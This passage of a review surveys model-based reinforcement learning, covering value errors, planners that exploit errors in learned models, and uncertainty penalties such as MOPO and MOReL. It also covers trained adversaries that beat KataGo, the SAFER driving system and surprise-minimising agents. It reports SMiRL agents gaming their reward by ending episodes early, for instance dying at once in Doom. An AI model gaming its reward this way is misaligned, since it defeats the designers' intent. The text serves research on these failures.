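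Stopping a rollout earlier keeps it where the dynamics models are more certain, so prediction error can't easily explain the decline. The value estimates became far too high, as Sims and colleagues' account predicts. The effect was much weaker on four maze tasks, where the score fell only from 43.2 to 32.7. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which errors accumulate in the value estimates when rollouts are short and in the dynamics when they are long.

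Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, got more mixed results with MBPO, which many of these systems build on. Here the robot kept collecting real data during training, so any state it visited could start a new rollout. With a learned model, MBPO often failed to improve at all on simulated control tasks. An exact model let it learn in tasks where it had failed, but in four of six tasks it still didn't consistently learn faster than soft actor-critic, the method it extends.

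The value errors also differed from those that Sims and colleagues found. With the learned model, most of the value estimates were far too low. The exact model greatly reduced this underestimation, so some value errors come from the learned dynamics. Part of the remaining problem came from training, because networks that train for a long time on changing data can lose their ability to learn. Periodically resetting the policy and value networks helped MBPO on some tasks.

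### Value errors in a planner that searches at every decision

*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy earned over 100 episodes. The estimates were too high by 15% on a task with 4-dimensional actions, by 231% on one with 36-dimensional actions, and by 746% and 2,159% on two humanoid tasks with 61-dimensional actions.

Lin and colleagues trace this failure to a mismatch between the learned policy and the planner. The value function estimates what the policy would earn, but the planner chooses the actions that the robot executes. If the policy would take a bad action that the planner avoids, the robot collects no data on how bad that action is.

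A six-state example shows how planning can leave an error in the value estimates uncorrected. The planner is given all the rewards and searches one step ahead. From the left-hand start, its search reaches the best ending, worth 10, so it always goes there. It never visits the other ending, whose inflated value therefore stays uncorrected. From the right-hand start, the ending lies beyond the planner's horizon, and the inflated value leads it to the worse ending. A policy that followed the value estimates without planning would have gone to the overrated ending at once, which would have corrected the error.

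One remedy trains the policy to stay close to actions the planner has executed, so the value function evaluates fewer unfamiliar actions. This method outperformed TD-MPC2 by large margins, especially on the humanoid tasks.

Planning during training can also correct value errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that a version of TD-MPC2 trained without planning gave every episode of a much stronger policy nearly the same value, which was far too low. Training with the MPPI planner partly corrected this, because MPPI's random samples led the robot to try actions that the robot's policy would have missed.

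### Go programs and trained adversaries

In Go, the rules determine exactly how each move changes the board, so a program needs no learned dynamics model. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, searches a tree of possible moves. A network suggests which moves to examine and estimates the probability of winning from each position. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

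In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo. The first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. They then trained a second opponent against the corrected program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This opponent led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

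This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attack won 95.7% of games with the passing rule and 97.3% without it. The attack still won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at ten million, in samples of only 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

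The attacker loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges these positions. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often one move before the capture. More search improved the estimate, because it lets the exact rules replace more of the network's evaluation. But the network also selects which moves the search examines, so KataGo may overlook the capture as well as misjudge the position before it.

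Deeper search can lead to worse decisions even when the rules are exact. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reviews artificial games in which this happens. The effect is strongest when there are many possible moves, when neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and when the evaluation has only a few distinct levels. It is not widespread in real games, though it occurs in some parts of chess.

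### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original attacker then won almost no games, but training the attacker further restored much of its success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often newly trained cyclic attackers won.

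| Network under attack | Moderate search | Heavy search |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | 97.3% (4,096 visits) | 72% (10 million) |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 47% (4,096) | 17.5% (100,000) |
| December 2023, same defence | 65% (4,096) | 27% (65,536) |
| May 2024, same defence | – | 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | – | 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% (65,536) |

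The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same researchers. The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences, but they show that every defended program remained beatable even with heavy search. The researchers estimate that the December 2023 network needs only 64 visits to play at a superhuman level, while the vision transformer needs 32,768 to match top human players.

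Each defence worked against the attacks used to train it. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one that had used less than 5% as much computation won 81% of games against it at 512 visits and only 4% at 4,096. In another attack, the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but also did worse against heavy search. A reader's comment on *Beyond the Board* suggested that these two attacks delay the disaster until it is too far ahead for the network to foresee. The decline with more search fits that idea, but nobody has tested it directly. The main cyclic attacks keep working against much more search, so they need another explanation.

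The vision transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolution with a transformer, and Tseng and colleagues describe that network as more robust but still vulnerable. They suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only against opponents with the same blind spots.

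The latest network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. KataGo's training was still running in 2026, and its latest major release added support for transformers, which play more strongly for the same computation. Neither change is evidence that the weakness is gone. Testing that would require training a new attacker against a current network, because the defended networks also looked safe until someone trained new attackers against them.

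### Separating dynamics errors from value errors

The clearest test is to replace one component at a time with a correct version. If exact dynamics remove a failure, the learned dynamics caused it, as with most of MBPO's low value estimates. If the failure remains, the next step is to correct the values as well. Sims and colleagues made both corrections in their simple environment but corrected only the dynamics on the benchmarks, so their evidence is stronger in the simple environment.

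A value function trained on a faulty model's rollouts keeps the resulting errors even if the planner is given exact dynamics after training. Those errors would then seem unrelated to the dynamics model. Sims and colleagues, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, avoided this problem by using the exact dynamics throughout training.

DINO-WM and LeWM have no learned value function when they plan towards a goal image, so they can't have an edge-of-reach problem. The adversarial plans on Wall came from errors in the learned dynamics, because correcting the recorded positions and retraining the model removed nearly all of them. But the distance to the goal image serves as a crude value estimate. When the only route leads through a distant door, a short plan that stops at the wall can end closer to the goal than one that heads for the door. A planner with exact dynamics would predict both endings correctly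 and still choose the plan that stops at the wall.

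## Subtracting a penalty for leaving the data

One way to stop a planner from choosing overrated plans is to lower the reward wherever the dynamics model may be wrong. The planner then maximises

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

instead of the original reward $r$. Here $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the model may be about taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets how much reward the planner will give up to avoid one unit of $u$. The new reward is still fixed, because neither $u$ nor $\lambda$ changes during planning.

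Suppose plan A has a predicted return of 10 and a total $u$ of 4, while plan B has a predicted return of 8 and a total $u$ of 0.5. Their penalised scores are $10 - 4\lambda$ and $8 - 0.5\lambda$, so the planner prefers B once $\lambda$ exceeds $2/3.5 \approx 0.57$. But if the estimator fails to detect the error in A's prediction and gives A a $u$ of 0.5 as well, both plans lose the same amount and the planner prefers A however large $\lambda$ is.

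A search through thousands of plans makes this worse. If a plan's predicted value is its true value plus an error, $V + E$, its penalised score is $V + E - \lambda u$. The search favours plans with a large $E - \lambda u$, which are the plans whose errors the estimator misses.

### What MOPO guarantees

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, used this reward for offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns only from recordings and never collects the data that would correct its model. They also proved a performance bound. The idea is easiest to see with single plans. Suppose that the penalty is always at least as large as the error, so $|E_i| \le \lambda u_i$ for every plan $i$. Let $S_i$ be the penalised score, $c$ the plan with the highest score, and $b$ any other plan. Then

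$$V_c \;\ge\; S_c \;\ge\; S_b \;\ge\; V_b - 2\lambda u_b .$$

The first step holds because the penalty is at least as large as any overestimate, and the second because the planner chose $c$. In the last step, the model's estimate for $b$ may be too low by up to $\lambda u_b$, and the penalty subtracts another $\lambda u_b$. So the chosen plan is at most $2\lambda u_b$ worse than any alternative $b$. If the recordings contain a good plan, its $u$ should be small, and the planner should do nearly as well as that plan.

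The full theorem concerns policies. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the true return of policy $\pi$, and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ the discounted total of $u$ that it collects in the model. The policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises the penalised return satisfies

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \,\{\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\}.$$

This requires two assumptions. The first is a known limit on the size of a state's true value, which lets us convert an error in the predicted next state into an error in the return. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, no value is larger than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size, and the theorem uses $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The second is that, for every state and action, $u$ is at least the distance between the predicted and true distributions of next states.

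The limit on values is a mild assumption, but nobody can check the condition on $u$ where there are no data. Even when both hold, the guarantee can be very weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\lambda$ is 99. If $u$ is 0.01 at every step, $\epsilon_u$ is 1 and the theorem allows a loss of 198, while the best and worst conceivable returns are only 200 apart.

In practice, Yu and colleagues train several networks that each predict the next state as a normal distribution, and use the largest predicted spread as $u$. They state that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee, and they tune $\lambda$ by hand, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't cover the system they tested.

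MOPO did well on two tasks that required leaving the data. In the first, it had to learn to make a simulated cheetah jump while running, from recordings of the cheetah running. The best recorded trajectory scored 1,809 on the new reward, MBPO (the same method without the penalty) scored 2,971, and MOPO scored 4,017. In the second, a four-legged robot that had only run straight ahead had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded trajectory scored 2,312, MBPO 14 and MOPO 2,531. A moderate penalty still lets the system try something new where the model seems reliable.

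### MOReL's boundary

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a boundary instead of a gradual penalty. They call a state-action pair known if they can guarantee that the model's prediction is within $\alpha$ of the truth, and unknown otherwise. In the modified model, every unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which has no exit and gives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, entering HALT is worth −100.

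A policy's value in this pessimistic model can exceed its true value only slightly, because of errors in the known region and in the estimated starting states. The price is that the best policy may itself need to enter the unknown region. If it first does so after $T$ steps, the resulting loss is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{T},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 73 for $T = 100$ but only 1.3 for $T = 500$. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method limited to the same recordings must suffer a comparable loss, up to a logarithmic factor. The recordings may simply not contain the information that the best policy needs.

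Their experiments show the same decline that a longer search can cause. Policies trained in the model without the boundary did well at first, but on three of four locomotion tasks their real performance dropped after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. With the boundary, performance rose almost steadily, and the policies' value in the pessimistic model never exceeded their real value by much.

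Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty has an advantage in principle because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to states the data covers. MOReL gives no credit for anything beyond the boundary. Yet Kidambi and colleagues report average scores of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO on 12 benchmark datasets. The two systems also train their policies differently, so the comparison doesn't show that a boundary is better than a gradual penalty.

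*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a milder version, in which a rollout ends when it enters an unfamiliar region and receives no further reward. This penalises entering the region only if continuing would have earned more than zero. If every step has a negative reward, as in many robot tasks, ending the rollout early would increase its total reward.

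### Disagreement in an ensemble

The most common source of $u$ is an ensemble, a set of dynamics models that differ in their random starting weights and in the order in which they see the training data. Each model $f_i$ receives the same state and action, and MOReL measures the largest difference between any two of their predictions:

$$u(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \| f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \| .$$

Where there are plenty of data, the models should agree. Elsewhere, the data don't determine their predictions, which tend to differ.

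Disagreement is not quite the same as the predicted spread that MOPO uses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that $u$ should measure uncertainty that comes from a lack of data and exclude randomness in the environment. Predicted spread can include that randomness, since a model of a die should predict a wide spread however many throws it was trained on. Yu and colleagues found that the two measures did about equally well on standard benchmarks, but predicted spread did better on the tasks that required leaving the data. Where they could compute the model's true error, using it as the penalty worked only slightly better than most of the estimates.

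MOBILE, the strongest penalty method in the tests by Sims and colleagues, instead penalises uncertainty about the *value* of the next state, so it ignores disagreement about details that don't affect the return. But it estimates this uncertainty from random samples, and *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the noise in such estimates causes problems during training.

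All these estimates fail when the models make the same mistake. The models learn from the same recordings, usually with the same network design, so a fault in the recordings or a shared tendency to generalise wrongly produces no disagreement among them.

Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* that a planner can exploit model errors even when it averages over an ensemble. They ran CEM on five simulated tasks and scored each plan by its average predicted reward across the ensemble. Larger ensembles earned more reward, though the gain beyond five models was marginal. In a task where a cup must catch a ball on a string, they doubled the reward for one type of model. But the planner still found actions for which the models predicted that the ball would pass through the cup, even though they predicted the collision correctly in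 ordinary rollouts. For a humanoid body, the planner found actions predicted to make it float in mid-air, and overestimated the reward at nearly every step.

The humanoid result is now of historical interest because later systems have learned to control such bodies. The experiment also used averaging, which is weaker than subtracting the disagreement. Tian and colleagues subtracted it in their 2026 tests on the Wall task, but this helped CEM less than their round-trip check did. Their five predictors had all learned from the same wrongly recorded positions.

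Ensemble size also affects performance. Ni and colleagues use disagreement only to decide when to end a rollout. Their average score on 12 locomotion datasets was 80.1 with 100 models, 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with five. Published penalty methods often use small ensembles, so their failures may partly reflect poor estimates of disagreement.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It usually reconstructs inputs like its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added this to a planner based on DINO-WM. They trained the autoencoder on the latent states of the same images as the world model. During planning, it receives each predicted latent state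 $\hat z_t$ and returns a reconstruction $y_t$, and CEM minimises

$$\|\hat z_{H+1} - z_g\|^2 + w \sum_t \|y_t - \hat z_t\|^2 ,$$

with both distances averaged over the numbers in the latent state.

In the experiments, a robot arm pushed small particles, pushed a rope or moved a cloth. Jing and Boularias deliberately kept the training sets small, with only 100 trajectories of five frames for the cloth. The table shows the final distance from the goal shape for each weight $w$, so lower is better.

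| Task | $w = 0$ | $w = 0.125$ | $w = 0.25$ | $w = 0.375$ | $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

Every penalty weight improved the results on the rope and the cloth. The gain on the particles was small, and the lowest weight made the result worse. Jing and Boularias suggest that a large penalty outweighs the goal. Each figure is an average over only five scenes, and the irregular results for the cloth suggest a lot of noise. Their main comparison also uses the best weight for each task, which favours their method through the optimiser's curse.

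The reconstruction error depends only on the predicted states, so it can't detect a plan whose predicted states are all familiar but whose actions would not produce them. Most of the failed plans on the Cube task looked like this.

### A denoising penalty

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, also check the actions. They take short windows $x$ of observations and actions from the recordings, add random noise, and train a network $g$ to remove it. The planner maximises the predicted return minus the sum of $\alpha\|g(x)-x\|^2$ over the plan's windows, where $\alpha$ has the same role as $\lambda$.

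The penalty has a basis in theory. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best possible denoiser satisfies

$$g(x) - x = \sigma^2\, \nabla_x \log p(x),$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the noisy data. The network therefore moves its input in the direction in which the data become denser, and moves it further where the log density rises more steeply. At the edge of the data, the correction is large and points back towards them.

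Boney and colleagues argue that a planner will not exploit errors in this network because the network represents the slope of the log density directly, but that seems too strong. If the recordings form two equal clusters, the slope exactly halfway between them is zero. Even a perfect denoiser then leaves that point unchanged, and the penalty is zero, although there may be very little data there. For instance, if the recordings show a car passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, a plan that drives straight at the obstacle lies between the two clusters.

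The penalty still helped a great deal in their experiments. In a simulated chemical reactor, the planner had to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour by adjusting three valves. The planner's model was trained on about half a million steps of operation. Without the penalty, gradient-based planning moved the valves abruptly, and the reactor's pressure exceeded its limit even though the model predicted it would not. With the penalty, the reactor stayed close to the model's predictions and reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than with the conventional controllers.

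They also tested three ensembles already trained on 300 episodes of the running cheetah task. CEM's average return was 10,955 without the penalty and 12,967 with it, though individual results varied by about 3,000. Gradient-based planning failed completely without the penalty and reached 12,796 with it. On a simple task with a pole on a cart, there was no exploitation to prevent, and the penalty did not noticeably change the plans.

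### Sampling whole trajectories

Diffuser, which Janner, Du and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a search method that favours plans resembling its training data. It trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used for generating images, on whole recorded trajectories of states and actions. It plans by starting with random noise and removing a little at a time until a trajectory remains. A second network estimates the return of the unfinished trajectory, and each step also moves the trajectory slightly towards a higher estimate. For a task with a goal, the planner can instead fix the first and last states and let the model fill in the rest.

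This replaces the separate dynamics model and the estimate of $u$. The samples tend to resemble the recordings, so the planner evaluates far fewer strange plans than CEM does. Generating the whole trajectory at once also avoids feeding each prediction into the next. The method worked well in simulated mazes that give a reward only at the goal, where methods that plan only a few steps ahead do poorly.

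But the return estimate still pulls the samples towards high scores. If the pull is strong enough, the samples leave the data, and the estimate may then be wrong. The model also learns to match actions to states only from examples, so it can generate a smooth path with actions that would not follow it. Replanning helps with this, but each plan requires many denoising steps.

### The cost of caution

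A penalty also lowers the score of good plans. The clearest example in MOPO's original results is a dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, that includes a million steps from a fully trained policy. Imitating the recordings scored 111.9, MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 56.0, and MOPO scored 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance present in its data. Later results are better. Ni and colleagues list 81.6 for MOPO on a newer version of the Hopper dataset, though several methods exceed 110 there.

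According to the theorem, this should not happen if $u$ is small wherever there are data. One possible reason is that $u$ also rises when the robot does something familiar but hard to predict. Lutter and colleagues saw disagreement increase when a walking robot touched the floor, so a penalty on disagreement partly penalises walking.

How well a cautious planner performs also depends on the quality of its data. MOReL reached a return of 3,642 on Hopper with data from a partly trained policy, but 2,354 with the same amount of data from random actions.

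### The case for doing without a penalty

Ni and colleagues argue that a planner should not assume the worst about everything unfamiliar. Their simplest example is a choice between two slot machines over 100 rounds. The data come from a player who used only the first machine, which pays half the time. The models in their ensemble disagreed roughly ten times as much about the second machine as about the first, so a large enough penalty makes the planner stay with the first machine, no matter how much the second pays.

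Their own method treats the ensemble as a set of possible worlds and maximises the average return over them. It also trains a policy that remembers what has happened in the current episode, so the policy can try the second machine a few times and then keep to the better one. If the second machine pays out 10% of the time, five trial plays lose about 2 wins. If it pays out 90% of the time, switching for all 100 rounds gains about 40.

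To test this on harder tasks, they added a penalty to their method and left the rest unchanged. They divided the disagreement by its average over the recordings, so that a given $\lambda$ has roughly the same effect on each dataset. The table shows average scores. The NeoRL recordings cover a narrower range of behaviour than the standard locomotion ones.

| Tasks | $\lambda = 0$ | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
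|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, standard (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Locomotion, NeoRL (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Ant in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Large penalties clearly hurt performance, and in the maze even the smallest one reduced it severely. The comparison somewhat favours $\lambda = 0$, because Ni and colleagues chose the other settings for the version without a penalty. The averages also do not show the large gains on individual datasets, such as one Hopper dataset where a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best $\lambda$ differed between the datasets that benefited, so a user would have to find it by testing.

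Ni and colleagues' method had mixed results against the best cautious methods. It had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, but only three of these leads were statistically significant. It ranked among the best on 5 of 7 datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. On the full set of maze tasks, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best cautious model-based method.

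The method still accounts for uncertainty by ending a rollout when the disagreement becomes too large. It then uses a learned value for the remaining steps, where MOReL would assign a very low value. So the evidence is against penalising every bit of disagreement, but it doesn't support trusting the model everywhere. It also fits the finding by Sims and colleagues that penalties worked partly by hiding errors in the value function, which longer rollouts reduce directly.

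Trying the second slot machine is harmless, but a surgical robot or a car can't always try an unfamiliar action safely. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest bringing the penalty back where safety is critical.

### Exploration reverses the sign

A system that can still collect data has a reason to seek out the situations that a penalty discourages. If it uses $r + \lambda u$ instead, plan A from the first example scores $10 + 4\lambda$ and plan B scores $8 + 0.5\lambda$, so it always chooses A. It then either finds that A is the better plan, as the model predicted, or collects data that help correct the model.

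Boney and colleagues kept subtracting their denoising penalty during data collection. On the cheetah and a four-legged robot, their system learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten. It kept returning to familiar movements, so the new recordings resembled the old ones. An ensemble method without the penalty learned more slowly but eventually did better.

COPlanner, a method from 2023, takes several actions that the current policy proposes, rolls each one forward through an ensemble of models, and totals the predicted reward and the models' disagreement. It subtracts the disagreement from the reward when generating imaginary data for training the policy, so the policy learns from predictions that are more likely to be right, but adds it when acting in the real environment, so the robot visits places where the model needs data. Adding COPlanner improved several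 existing systems on simulated control tasks.

What $u$ measures matters more when its sign is positive. Disagreement shrinks as data accumulate, but the predicted spread of a die's rolls does not, so a system that rewarded spread could keep throwing the die forever. The positive sign also sends the robot where its predictions are least reliable, including places where it could do damage.

### Staged failures in a driving system

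*SAFER*, from November 2026, starts from the problem that the situations a self-driving car's model most needs to learn about include crashes. Recordings of competent driving contain few mistakes, so the model can't predict the consequences of a mistake well. A penalty on the uncertainty $u$ would keep the planner close to the recorded driving, but would also prevent it from driving better than the recordings. Adding $u$ as a bonus would lead the planner to cause accidents so that the model could learn from them.

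The system's data come from mistakes that other drivers make in a simulator. Some of these drivers are partly trained programs that brake late, leave their lane or run red lights. In other cases, a script makes an expert program keep accelerating where it would normally brake, or brake where it would normally drive on. The script withholds braking only while the expert could still stop in time. The recordings include any crashes that result. The expert labels every state with the action it would have taken and an estimate of the state's value, so the data show both what a mistake leads to and how to recover from it.

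Every tenth of a second, the planner considers 135 candidate manoeuvres of 1.6 seconds each, keeps the best 16, and samples again around them. It scores each candidate by its predicted return minus a penalty on the predicted probability of a collision. The penalty depends on this predicted risk and not on the model's uncertainty, which $u$ measures. The planner therefore penalises a familiar manoeuvre that usually ends in a crash, but adds no penalty to an unfamiliar one if the model predicts that it is safe.

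The network that predicts collisions is also learned, so the search could exploit its errors. The training therefore includes a rule that braking harder must not raise the predicted risk, which excludes one kind of error. The penalty has an upper limit, so its size relative to the predicted return determines how much risk the planner accepts.

After this training, the system keeps learning from its own driving. It updates the dynamics model, the reward predictions and the collision predictions, but not the value function or the imitation of the expert, because only the expert could supply new labels for those. According to *SAFER*, updating the reward and collision predictions as well as the dynamics made every type of collision rarer.

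In the CARLA simulator, the system completed 95% of its routes on average, the highest figure among the methods compared. In a second simulator, MetaDrive, it scored 53.4 per episode in ordinary traffic and 49.0 in traffic designed to be dangerous, again the highest in both cases. In CARLA, it received an exact overhead map from the simulator instead of camera images, so the effect of perception errors was largely untested. The data also cover only the kinds of failure that the partly trained drivers and the scripts produced, so the collision predictor has to generalise to any other kind.

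## Rewarding familiar observations

An uncertainty penalty corrects for errors in the dynamics model, so it would be zero if the model were exact. Another proposal rewards the system for familiar observations and penalises it for strange ones, even when it predicts the strange ones correctly. This might also protect against a badly written task reward, since plans that exploit such a reward often look odd. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) suggest this use for surprise minimising reinforcement learning (SMiRL), which they developed to produce useful behaviour without any task reward.

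### How SMiRL computes its reward

SMiRL trains a policy and needs no dynamics model. At each step of an episode, it does the following:

1. Fit a probability density $p_\theta$ to the states seen so far in the episode.
2. Take an action and observe the next state $s$.
3. Give the policy the reward $r = \log p_\theta(s)$.
4. Add $s$ to the record and fit the density again.

For most tasks, Berseth and colleagues treat each number in the state as an independent normal variable. Apart from a constant, the reward is then

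$$r(s) = -\sum_i \log\sigma_i \;-\; \frac12\sum_i z_i^2, \qquad z_i = \frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $i$-th number so far. The first term is larger when the readings have been steady, and the second is a penalty for departing from their average. For the game Tetris, the density instead records how often each of the board's 40 cells has held a block. If a cell has been full 10% of the time, finding it empty contributes $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.1$ to the reward, and finding it full contributes $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$.

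The same state can earn different rewards at different times because the density keeps changing. SMiRL therefore adds the density's parameters $\theta$ and the number of steps so far to the policy's input. The reward is a fixed function of this larger state. Including $\theta$ also lets the policy learn to accept a few strange states now if they lead to a situation that will soon become familiar. A planner could use the same reward by updating $\theta$ along each rollout.

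### Why the environment has to be unstable

In Tetris, SMiRL stopped losing games after 3,000 rounds of training, matching an agent trained on the game's penalty for losing. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, and to stay on a pedestal while random forces and flying boxes hit it. Agents rewarded for novelty did badly on these tasks. In Tetris, they built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them.

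In all these tasks, disorder grows unless the agent prevents it, so keeping observations familiar takes skill, unlike in a quiet environment, where doing nothing is enough. Berseth and colleagues measured the difference by estimating the entropy of the visited states, which is higher when they are more varied. They compared SMiRL and a novelty-seeking agent with a random policy.

| Environment | Novelty-seeking minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
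|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, Defend the Line | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Assault (Atari) | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders (Atari) | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

A negative sum indicates an unstable environment, where random behaviour produces about as much variety as seeking novelty. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games, which lack a clearly negative sum.

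SMiRL agents also exploited their reward by ending episodes early, because a new episode returned them to a familiar starting state. In Doom, the agent learned to die as soon as possible, so Berseth and colleagues had to make it invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent quickly stacked pieces in a single tower and lost, until they changed the game to continue the same episode after a loss.

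### Who decides what is familiar

A density fitted to the *training data* makes everything common in the recordings familiar, including any crashes. It also penalises a harmless new wallpaper.

SMiRL measures familiarity against the agent's own history, so any behaviour becomes familiar if the agent repeats it often enough. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) added the SMiRL reward to a system that sets hourly electricity prices for simulated office workers. The system learned to move their consumption out of the expensive hours and into a large peak just before them. Such peaks would harm the grid if many buildings produced them, but the main reward counted only the cost of the energy. Arnold and colleagues blame this omission, not the SMiRL term. A familiarity reward is supposed to help when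 the main reward omits something, but here it made energy use more regular without preventing the peak.

Human behaviour is a third possible standard. It would allow anything people commonly do, including their mistakes, and would discourage good solutions that no person would think of.

The choice of features matters too. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss surprise in the form of a conversation. In it, Thornton imagines four camera robots that should film a football match. All of them minimise surprise, and all see a pink blob in one corner of the image:

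- The first expects the colours that solid objects usually have in a stadium. It moves around to get a sharper view of the blob and crashes into a barrier.
- The second takes its probabilities from the image itself, finds nothing unusual and does nothing.
- The third expects neighbouring pixels to form a texture. It wanders off and ends up in a back room, looking at a tartan flag.
- The fourth understands the world much as people do. It recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

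Even the robot with the most human expectations stops filming.

### The dark-room problem

The free-energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, holds that organisms act to keep their surprise low. Surprise is defined as $-\log p(s)$, the negative of SMiRL's reward. Critics object that such an organism would find a dark, unchanging room and stay there.

Friston replies that surprise depends on the organism's model of the world. An animal that expects varied surroundings would find a dark room very surprising and leave. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* expresses this as the difference between $H[S]$, the entropy of the states alone, and $H[S\,|\,m]$, their long-term surprise under a model $m$ that includes the animal's expectations.

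This reply does not help basic SMiRL, because its density is estimated only from the current episode. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) tested a surprise-minimising agent in a maze where nothing else moved. The agent learned to stand still, and it scored zero on the Atari game Freeway.

A designer can influence which observations count as familiar by initializing the density with chosen examples. When Berseth and colleagues initialized it with a picture of a checkerboard in Tetris, the agent built a similar pattern. On a walking task, they combined SMiRL with the usual reward and initialized the density with eight recordings of walking. The humanoid learned faster and fell less often.

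Sun and Firestone argued in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that Friston's reply explains too much. If people leave the room because they predict that they will, the same kind of prediction could explain any behaviour. Hunger doesn't solve the problem either, since growing hunger in an empty room is easy to predict.

There were two responses. *Controlled Optimism*, by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, proposes that organisms have optimistic predictions, some of them innate, and act to make them true. For instance, an animal keeps predicting adequate blood sugar during a famine, so it looks for food. *Curious Inferences*, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, argues that keeping surprise low over a long period requires learning about the world now, which means leaving the room.

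Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answered that people would also leave a room where a drip and a thermostat met all their bodily needs. They added that which predictions are optimistic depends on what someone wants, so the theory brings back the desires it was supposed to replace. They also objected that Seth and colleagues did not say how long the period should be.

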